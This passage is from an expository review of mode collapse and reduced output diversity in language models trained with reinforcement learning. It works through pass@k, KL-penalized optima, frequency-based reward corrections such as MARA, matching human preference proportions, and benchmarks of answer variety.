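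In a drug-design task, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 different high-scoring molecules, while the established method REINVENT found 5,695. When the researchers restricted the allowed chemical reactions, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. On a grid with several equally good regions, IPS-GRPO reduced the distance from the target distribution by 89% in two dimensions, but by only 29% in four.

### Accuracy on one try and coverage over many

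Much of the evidence from reasoning models uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of success within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

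*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better on one try, but their base models overtook them as the number of tries, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

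Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This recovered only a little of the loss, so lower entropy explains only part of it.

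The competition between A and B cannot cause this decline by itself, because the chance of a correct answer to that problem keeps rising. More likely, training on some problems suppresses approaches that other problems need. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes the decline to how neural networks learn tasks in sequence, not to a fundamental flaw in reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR doesn't take a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can already do. Later results show that this limit isn't fixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method gives a model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of its ability, then applies reinforcement learning. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger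 model expanded coverage.

A stronger teacher may not be necessary, however. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on varied correct solutions that it had written itself, then trained it with GRPO. Its pass@64 was 2 to 7 points higher on six benchmarks than with GRPO alone.

### Variety among correct answers

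A model that always repeats the same correct solution has a perfect pass@k, so this measure can miss mode collapse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore defines collapse by the distribution among correct solutions only, so moving probability from wrong answers to right ones doesn't count as collapse.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measure the probability that two correct responses give different solutions. In the three-answer example, this falls from 0.47 at the start to 0.17 when C reaches 0.1%, while accuracy rises from 80% to 99.9%. Their benchmark has five kinds of problem for which a program can tell solutions apart. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with three RLVR algorithms, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem type. Before training, the model solved 73 of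 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after one of the algorithms only 22.

They also tested a replay method that stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all the stored solutions equally. Accuracy and variety were both higher than with the same algorithms without replay, which supports the idea that solutions disappear because the model stops sampling them.

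Leading commercial models show little variety on the same benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-coloring problems eight times each, correctly every time, but gave an average of only 1.16 different colorings per problem. D'Aliberti and colleagues could not test these models before and after each stage of training, so it is unclear how much of the lack of variety comes from rewards.

Confidence can rise along with concentration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by how far confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 0.312 to 0.362. They attribute this to the objective, arguing that without an entropy term every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. That claim is too strong when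 several correct responses tie for the highest reward, because a policy can split its probability among them and still be optimal.

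## The view that a penalty for leaving the reference model is enough

The linearity argument applies to objectives that contain only expected reward. RLHF usually adds a KL penalty, which depends on the model's own probabilities, so its objective is no longer linear and its optimum can spread probability over many responses. Korbak and colleagues defend RLHF on this basis. They attribute collapse to the reward-only objective and argue that the penalty prevents it by giving the model a whole distribution to match instead of a single best response to find.

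### The optimum with a KL penalty

For a fixed prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) added up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

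J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore unique, and it gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model might give.

In the earlier coin example, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0.99 for tails, the best policy without a penalty always answers heads. If the reference model answers heads half the time, the best policy answers heads 52.5% of the time with a penalty of β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.01, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.001. If the two rewards are equal, the fair coin is the only optimum for every positive β, which no fixed reward could achieve without the penalty.

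### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for π* has the same form, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

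The size of β matters to this reading. Suppose the reference model gives one response 60% of the time and another 40%, and their chances of being inoffensive are 50% and 90%. Bayes' rule gives the second response a probability of 0.36/(0.30 + 0.36), or 55%. With β = 0.1, the likelihoods are raised to the tenth power and the second response gets 99.6%. This is still a Bayesian update in form, but it counts the same evidence ten times.

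Korbak and colleagues see a practical advantage in separating the choice of a target distribution from the task of approximating it, because a developer can then tell a badly chosen target from a failure to reach a good one. They also point out that reward maximization without the penalty degenerates, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which fits a target distribution without maximizing a reward, works well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it fits a target distribution. The comparison supports their account of collapse, but it doesn't show whether the target has the frequencies anyone wants.

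### Setting frequencies through the reward

The formula for π* also works backwards. Suppose a developer wants some distribution p that gives every response at least a little probability. The developer can set

r(y) = β log [ p(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Then π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) equals p(y), Z equals 1, and p is the unique optimum. Neither p nor π_ref changes during training, so r is a fixed reward that scores one response at a time. With the penalty, a per-response reward can therefore specify a distribution.

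*Direct Preference Optimization* relies on the same relation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference training, gives the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model as β log(π/π_ref). It describes this reward as undefined where the reference model gives a response zero probability, and poorly calibrated where that probability is small.

The drawback is that the reward now reflects how often responses should occur instead of how good they are. GPT-4o answered heads in 85% of coin flips. To make the flips fair this way, a developer would have to reward tails by 1.73β more than heads, although tails is no better an answer.

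The required bonus also differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose 10% of the reference model's stories for some prompt mention a woman, the developer wants 50%, and the stories are otherwise equally good. A bonus b for mentioning a woman multiplies the odds of a mention by exp(b/β). The odds must rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so b must be β ln 9, or about 2.2β. On a prompt where the share starts at 30%, the same bonus raises the odds from 3:7 to 27:7, so 79% of the stories mention a woman.

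| Share in the reference model | Share after a bonus of β ln 9 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% |

To reach 50% everywhere, the developer has to estimate the reference model's share for each prompt and set a separate bonus. Where the share starts at 70%, the developer has to deduct 0.85β instead. People who compare two stories could not supply such scores, since the right score depends on how often the reference model writes each kind of story. A uniform bonus can also make unequal treatment worse. If the 10% and 30% prompts came from two groups of users, the bonus would widen the gap between them from 20 to 29 percentage points.

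The bonus is also correct for only one β and one reference model. If the developer halves β without changing the bonus, the share on the first prompt becomes 90% instead of 50%. If training runs in rounds and each round takes the current model as its new reference, as in iterative GRPO, the share would be 50% after one round, 90% after two and nearly 99% after three.

### The strength of the penalty

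Few developers choose rewards to produce particular frequencies. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, ask what the optimum looks like with ordinary rewards and typical values of β. When one compares two responses, Z cancels:

log [ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = log [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β

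If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this β as commonly used. The second response still has a positive probability, but it is too small for the response to be sampled in practice.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of the penalty weight β for RLHF and DPO higher, at 0.01 to 0.1, and find much the same problem. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first response. If 80% of people prefer one response, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing the reward by β = 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, so a model that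 initially gave both responses equally often would end up giving the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Even a 51–49 preference becomes 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01.

Without a KL penalty, the majority's choice would get all the probability, so it is misleading to attribute the loss of variety to the penalty itself, as Slocum and colleagues do. Their analysis does identify a real difficulty. The penalty both rewards entropy and penalizes text that is unlikely under the reference model, and β controls the two together. Raising β preserves more variety, but it also holds the model closer to the reference model's faults.

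Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own weight, α. The optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

With α = 1 and a reference model that favors neither option, an 80–20 preference produces an 80–20 split. In tests on Mistral-7B, however, quality began to fall before α reached 1, and the best settings lay between 1 and the usual α = β. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data is one reason. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and if much of that disagreement was error, favoring the majority removes some of it.

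### Equal rewards and the direction of the penalty

With verifiable rewards, the last term in the ratio formula is zero for any two correct responses, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them for any β. In the earlier example, the reference model gives 50% to correct answer A, 30% to correct answer B and 20% to wrong answer C. The optimum at β = 0.1 gives A 62.5%, B 37.5% and C about 0.001%.

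GX-Chen and colleagues also consider this a failure, since a rare correct answer never becomes more likely relative to a common one. Whether it counts as "collapse" depends on the standard of comparison. They call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. But compared with the reference model, A and B have lost no variety. The penalty can preserve the reference model's spread, but it doesn't widen one that was too narrow to begin with.

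When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, the penalty strength β determines which is more likely after training. In one simulation, a response with reward 0.75 started out about 6.7 times as likely as a response with reward 1. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.132, and that the response with the higher reward is more likely only when β is below that value.

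Some researchers have blamed collapse on the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, D(π ‖ π_ref), goes by the name of reverse KL, and textbooks describe it as "mode seeking". The forward version, D(π_ref ‖ π), has a reputation for covering every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to cases where the fitted distribution is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model can represent many peaks, so the shape of the optimum matters more than the direction from which training approaches it. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

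π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the reference model's ratios, and a weak penalty again favors the best response.

The penalty's direction still affects how severe the concentration is. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0.9, a forward penalty with β = 0.001 gives the better one 99.5% of the probability and the other 0.5%, a ratio of about 200. The reverse penalty gives a ratio of more than 10⁴³. A developer who wants to keep a minority answer available might care about the difference, though neither penalty gives close to an even split.

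### Extra reward for rare good responses

The correction that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), is a frequency bonus restricted to good responses. The developer sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the responses that reach it, the program takes the one that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z. Rewards below the threshold stay as they are, and each good response y receives

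r̄(y) = r(z) + β log [ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ]

Good responses that are rarer in the reference model get a larger bonus, and at the optimum all good responses are equally likely. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward becomes 1.051. The optimum then splits almost all the probability evenly between A and B.

MARA needs no measure of how different two responses are, but without one it evens out texts rather than ideas, so an idea that the model can phrase in many ways still gets a larger share. The threshold matters a lot because, among responses above it, better ones have no advantage over worse ones, and strange texts that happen to pass earn the largest bonuses. In practice, the program picks the anchor from the current batch, so the reward for one response depends partly on the others.

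In the simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1.0 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, across several values of β and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one run. In most runs that number was 1, which the model had favored from the start. The optimum cannot explain the runs that ended with 2, because equal rewards should have kept 1 more likely. Those runs fit better with random drift from training on finite samples. With MARA, the model learned to give the two numbers almost equally often in many runs.

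They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts, using a reward model to score the responses. The table compares MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a related algorithm. The first column is the score from a second reward model not used in training, and the second is the average number of functionally distinct answers.

| Model | Separate reward score | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
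| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The evidence is stronger for higher quality than for greater variety. The standard errors on the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so the gain over the untrained model is uncertain. Semantic diversity fell under every method. In two drug-design tasks, adding MARA to REINVENT increased the number of different high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%, but measures of broader structural variety hardly changed.

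### Targets that a model cannot reach

So far the analysis has assumed that the model can represent the optimum. Dymetman examines what happens with right-or-wrong rewards when it can't. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to correct responses, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. One could sample from it without any training by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones. All policies that are always correct earn the same reward, but a weak penalty favors the filtered model because it is the closest of them to the reference model in KL divergence.

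Dymetman's toy case has five answers, with reference probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The first three are correct, so the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36%. If the model can represent this distribution, it is the best choice when β is small enough. Suppose instead that training can reach only two policies. The first is close to the filtered model but is wrong 7% of the time. The second gives the third answer 88% of the time and is wrong only 2% of the time. The table shows their scores on the penalized objective. Distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn a policy into the filtered model.

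| Policy | Correct | Distance from filtered model | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 93% | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.968 |

The concentrated policy scores higher on the penalized objective whenever β is below about 0.064. Weakening the penalty moves the ideal optimum towards the filtered model, but can move the best reachable policy away from that model.

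Dymetman argues that language models are prone to this because memorizing one correct text is easier than reproducing the right proportions among all correct texts, which requires the model to coordinate its choices at every token. To illustrate, Dymetman trained a tiny model to write sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and rewarded sequences whose first and last digits matched. The model generated each digit from only the one before, so it had no access to the first digit when generating the last. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half of its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

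Another policy of the same simple kind would have been much closer to the filtered model, at a distance of 0.37 instead of 0.67. But a model this limited has to give up accuracy to gain coverage. The policy that best fits the filtered model by forward KL writes valid sequences only 39% of the time, while the collapsed policy almost always does. Someone who needs valid answers would reasonably choose the collapsed policy.

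Large language models can remember the first digit, so the experiment is little guide to how large the problem is for them. Dymetman cites work showing that, for some simple checks, no ordinary token-by-token model can match the filtered model exactly, but the size of the error in practice is largely unexplored. Dymetman also found collapse in a version of the toy model that could represent the target. Training with a small β from the start quickly moved the model towards one valid sequence, but starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced the collapse.

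These results qualify the claim by GX-Chen and colleagues that the direction of the divergence is a minor issue. Their claim depends on the model being flexible enough to reach its target. When a model falls short, the errors it makes depend on the divergence used, so Dymetman favors divergences that reward covering the filtered model.

### Proportions of human preferences

Preserving the reference model's proportions is of little use to someone who wants the proportions found among people. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a population that prefers apples to oranges by 70% to 30%. They want a model that recommends the two fruits in those proportions. For responses in general, their goal is

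π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where r is the Bradley–Terry reward and the sum runs over all possible responses.

With β = 1, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies these preferences by the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model recommends apples 80% of the time, the result is

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%

If the reference model recommends apples only 20% of the time, the trained model recommends them 37% of the time. In this two-fruit case, the optimum at β = 1 matches the population only if the reference model recommends each fruit half the time. A perfect reward model doesn't remove the error, because the penalty causes it. Xiao and colleagues show that penalties using other measures from a broad family called f-divergences also leave the bias in place.

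They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the reference model gives one response almost all the probability and the trained model does not reflect the minority's preference. Such imbalances were common in pairs of responses they sampled from Llama-2-7B. The reference model usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the reason. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so a long response can be vastly less likely than a short one that is no better.

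Xiao and colleagues then show that the term to add to the reward to produce the right proportions is −log π(y), apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Its average is the policy's entropy, so the objective becomes expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns equal probability to every possible text.

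However, most possible texts are gibberish, and the plain version of the method produced a lot of it. Perplexity measures how unlikely the tokens of a text are, on average, under a model. For the small model OPT-1.3B, it was about 7 after ordinary RLHF and 2,344 after training with the entropy term. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the entropy term to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

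The restricted version came closer to people's preferences as the reward model represents them. On pairs of responses, the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama, the average response length also rose from 108 to 254. Despite the closer match to preferences, Llama's output became less varied as measured by the reported entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

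The goal of matching the proportions of people's preferences suits some choices better than others. If 90% of people prefer a clear explanation to a muddled one, few of them want the model to give the muddled one a tenth of the time. Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to prompts where the response depends on opinion or taste, but responses to those prompts also differ in quality. A single Bradley–Terry reward doesn't distinguish a response that suits a minority taste from one that is worse.

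### Where the view holds

Korbak and colleagues are right that the penalty changes what a fixed reward can specify. Their confidence in the penalty has held up less well than their way of analyzing training, and even critics of the penalty now begin by identifying an objective's target distribution. The penalty gives the most protection when acceptable responses earn exactly equal rewards and the reference model already produces them in the right proportions.

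Training can lose those proportions even then, because of the sampling noise described earlier. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, this noise lowers expected entropy even when every response earns the same reward. A strong KL penalty counteracts the drift but also limits gains in reward. The paper's alternative, conditional KL, penalizes only changes in the distribution among correct responses, which leaves the model freer to shift probability away from wrong ones.

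Calibration is harder for the penalty to preserve, because rewarding correctness directly undermines it. Korbak and colleagues argue for preserving a model's distribution partly because large models' uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. In the earlier example, where A is right for 70 of 100 indistinguishable questions and B for the other 30, a calibrated reference model gives A 70% of the time. The penalized optimum gives A more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1, and 78% even at β = 1.

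Developers lose all this protection if they leave the penalty out. Dymetman notes that some recent work on RLVR recommends omitting it on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

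## The view that a model should give its single best answer

A KL penalty is justified only if the spread it preserves is worth having. Korbak and colleagues assume that it is, and treat concentration on the top-scoring text as a failure even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Some alignment researchers disagree. They argue that if the reward is perfect, everyone should want a model that always gives the top-scoring text. In their view, a developer who also wants variety should put it into the objective, because keeping the model close to web text is an indirect way to get it.

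### Why the best choice is usually not random

A random choice can't beat the best option, by the linearity argument. Someone who asks for the shortest route through a maze gains nothing from a model that sometimes gives the second shortest. This is also true when the model is uncertain. In the earlier example of a hundred indistinguishable questions, always giving the likelier answer was right more often than giving each answer in proportion to its probability.

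People often choose each answer in proportion to how likely it is to be right, a habit known as probability matching. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always did so, while rats almost always chose the better option. They also explain that randomness helps in a game against an opponent, such as rock, paper, scissors, where a predictable player loses, and in repeated attempts by someone who can't remember the earlier ones.

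Korbak and colleagues attribute the problem to treating a language model as a policy. A policy is meant to choose good actions, while a generative model is meant to reproduce a distribution. The right description depends on how the model is used. Only the quality of the choice matters in a program that books flights, but when people consult a model as a store of human knowledge and common sense, closeness to what people write may be valuable in itself.

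Real rewards are also imperfect, and the top-scoring text may have faults that the reward model fails to detect. A reference model trained on human text offers some protection, much as a prior does in Bayesian inference. People who want a single best answer can therefore accept a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference. The penalty keeps the model trying different responses and slows its drift into text that the reward model scores inaccurately. They would still regard it as a safeguard during training, not as a description of the final model they want.

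### Scoring each attempt with the earlier ones in view

Someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem can reward each attempt based on the ones before it. If y₁ is the first response to a prompt x, the second response earns r(x, y₁, y₂), which is low when y₂ repeats y₁. This is still a per-response reward, with x and y₁ together as the prompt. The linearity argument therefore still applies, and some optimal policy always gives the same second response to x and y₁. But that response differs from the first, so the set can be varied even though the model has zero entropy at every step.

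Suppose exactly one of three approaches solves a problem, and A has a 60% chance of being the right one, B 30% and C 10%. The table compares ways of choosing which to try.

| Way of choosing | Solved within two tries | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | Infinite |
| At random, in proportion to the chances | 68% | 3 |
| At random, in proportion to their square roots | 64% | 2.7 |
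| A, then B, then C | 90% | 1.5 |

The square roots come from Eysenbach and Levine. If a policy without memory tries the right approach with probability π each time, it needs 1/π tries on average. If each approach has probability p of being the right one, the expected number of tries is Σ p/π, which is smallest when π is proportional to √p. An entropy bonus of weight 1 with a reward of ½ log p produces exactly this policy. But when the model can see what has already failed, trying the approaches in a fixed order works much better. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, a doctor tries treatments until a patient recovers, and a doctor who keeps notes does not need to choose treatments at random.

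Current models can give varied answers when they can see their earlier ones. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that call for varied answers. In ten independent responses to a prompt, GPT-4o gave 2.9 meaningfully different answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. The study also compared three models with eight human writers on 100 of the prompts. Rewording the prompt or asking for originality added little variety. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the humans' variety.

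Kang and Zhang (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, found a similar effect when they collected 500 Chinese place names from DeepSeek-V3.1. Asking for one name at a time produced 11 different names, asking for five produced 22, and asking for ten produced 80. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for naming any of 20 hidden places. With independent samples, the model converged on one place. When it listed 16 different places in each response, its coverage rose to 77%. Switching to lists also restored variety to a model that had already collapsed.

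Kang and Zhang used variety during training to improve the model's single answer. For longer problems, such as those in mathematics, they had the model draft several different plans in sequence, then trained it to produce the resulting solutions from the original prompt alone. For games, the model listed several different moves at each step of training. At test time, it worked as usual, without seeing earlier attempts. A model trained to list moves in this way solved 34% of puzzles in the game Sokoban, compared with 16% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

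Seeing its earlier answers isn't enough to make a model give different ones. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to write several answers in one response but scored the answers with an ordinary fixed reward. The variety of strengths among the answers stopped growing early in training. To encourage variety, the reward has to penalize repetition or favor answers that succeed in different ways, which requires some measure of difference.

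Asking for several answers can also make the first one worse. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give either one medical diagnosis or three different ones. Training for three raised the coverage score from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%. Much of this drop may come from the format, because the model trained for one diagnosis also fell to 42% when asked for three. But on programming problems, the same kind of training raised first-answer accuracy from 29% to 49%.

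### Users whose conversations share no memory

Rewards that depend on earlier attempts work only within one conversation. If a thousand people ask for the same thing in separate conversations, each prompt is the same and contains no earlier answer, so a model that always gives its best first answer gives everyone the same one. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times to name a gray filly living in the mountains, three of its suggestions were "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist", while eight human writers all suggested different names.

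A training program could compare answers across conversations and lower the reward for common ones. But the model would not see the other conversations when it answered, so it could vary its answers only by choosing at random, unless an operator put something different into each prompt, such as a random number. The reward for an answer such as "Silver Mist" would also no longer be fixed, because it would depend on how often the model was currently suggesting it.

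*The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a history that the model cannot see. The method stores internal representations of past responses, groups similar mistakes and penalizes the more common kinds more heavily. This made the model's attempts more varied. But the method penalizes only errors, so it does not directly help a rare correct answer that is losing out to a common one.

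Even within one conversation, these rewards can't make a model simulate a fair coin. If the reward for each flip favors whichever side has come up less often, the model can earn full reward by alternating heads and tails. The totals are even, but anyone can predict the next flip, and every new conversation can start with heads.

### Counting only the good answers

The loss of variety matters less if the answers that disappear in training are mostly bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for this possibility. It measures variety only among outputs that meet a standard of quality, because random tokens are extremely varied but useless.

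The study's 108 programming prompts describe a program's input but leave open what it should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched. The score was the number of different valid programs divided by 32. For 100 story prompts, a language model judged the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. A pair scored highly only if both stories were good and differed from each other.

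The table compares models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with related models after reinforcement learning. The figures are effect sizes, which are differences measured in units of standard deviation. Positive numbers mean the models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | 3.19 | 5.79 |
| Variety among good outputs | 2.49 | 2.76 |
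| Variety of content, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |
| Variety of wording | −1.20 | 3.60 |

By this account, reinforcement learning reduces variety in the usual sense but increases the variety that is useful to users. DPO's gain over SFT on programs was smaller, at 0.39, and not statistically significant. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, those from the preference-trained models were more repetitive than those from the SFT models. The preference-trained models scored higher overall because far more of their programs worked.

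The result for stories is doubtful, because the raw scores in the paper's appendix don't match the reported effect. These scores allow nine like-for-like comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning. Average quality rises from 59 out of 100 with SFT to 90 with reinforcement learning, but the difference between stories falls from 57 to 27. The combined score is 19.4 for SFT and 18.7 for reinforcement learning, which scores higher in only four of the nine comparisons. On these figures, the gain in quality roughly cancels the loss of variety. Both kinds of model still score well above most of the base models.

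The result for programs may depend on the number of samples. Suppose that one model writes valid programs 40% of the time, spread evenly over 100 behaviors, and another writes them 80% of the time, spread evenly over 20. In 32 samples, the first model's valid programs cover 12 different behaviors on average, and the second's cover about 15. In 320 samples, the first covers 72 and the second only 20. Shypula and colleagues call for tests of whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner as samples increase.

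NoveltyBench also takes quality into account, but its results are less favorable. Its utility score gives no credit for repeated answers and less credit for later ones, on the assumption that users lose patience. Google's small Gemma 2 2B scored 4.63 out of 10, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 3.77. Shypula and colleagues, by contrast, generally found more variety among good outputs in larger models. The NoveltyBench results do support their case for counting quality, since Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of any model but had a utility of only 2.81. NoveltyBench didn't compare models before and after reward training, so its results can't establish what that training does.

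Later work doesn't settle the matter either. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that semantic diversity in summaries fell from 0.46 after SFT to 0.24 after DPO. That measure doesn't account for quality, and summaries of the same article should be similar. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the effect of preference training on diversity depends on which kind of diversity researchers measure and how. One of those studies found a larger loss of diversity among responses to a single prompt than across different prompts.

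### Tasks with and without a single best answer

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight types according to what would count as a meaningful difference between responses. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. A mathematics problem may have one answer but several methods, and a riddle can vary in almost every way.

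Treating tasks that have one correct answer like tasks that have many can do harm. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or gave models general instructions to be diverse, the models gave about two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. When the prompt described the kind of variety that suited the task, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to one answer on those questions and gave more varied responses elsewhere. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues also found that meaningful variety doesn't necessarily collapse during preference training, although earlier studies had found that token entropy fell.

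The case for a single best answer is strongest for factual questions and for decisions that one person makes once. It fails for sampling tasks because no outcome is best. In NoveltyBench, GPT-4o's five rolls of an imaginary 20-sided die were each valid, but all fell between 13 and 17.

A similar problem arises when a model simulates survey respondents. Suppose 60% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement. A model that gives each respondent's most likely answer would report 100% agreement in both groups. Each guess is the best available, but the results overstate agreement and hide the difference between the groups.

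When a model retries a hard problem with its failed attempts in context, it can choose the most promising remaining approach each time. If a search program draws many attempts in parallel, no attempt can take the others into account, so the model needs some randomness or a different instruction for each one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that training for the top score is reasonable when a model gives only one answer and the developer knows how to score it. But when a program will pick the best of many answers, they argue that training should reward variety even if the final score is known in advance, because near-copies give the program little to choose from.

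Recommendations are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times for the best car to get in 2023, and it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. The eight human writers named eight different cars. Each of them would probably have named the same car if asked again, so GPT-4o's consistency is normal for a single adviser. But five buyers who asked five different people would get more varied advice.

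## The view that a distribution can be stated inside one response

A doctor who always names the most likely illness can add that it is only 60% likely and list the alternatives. If a model does the same, a single response contains a distribution, and a judge can score it without looking at any other response. On this view, how widely a model spreads its own probability matters less, because the user can read the uncertainty or the range of options in the text. Calibration supports the view best, since a fixed reward can make an honest statement of confidence the highest-scoring response.

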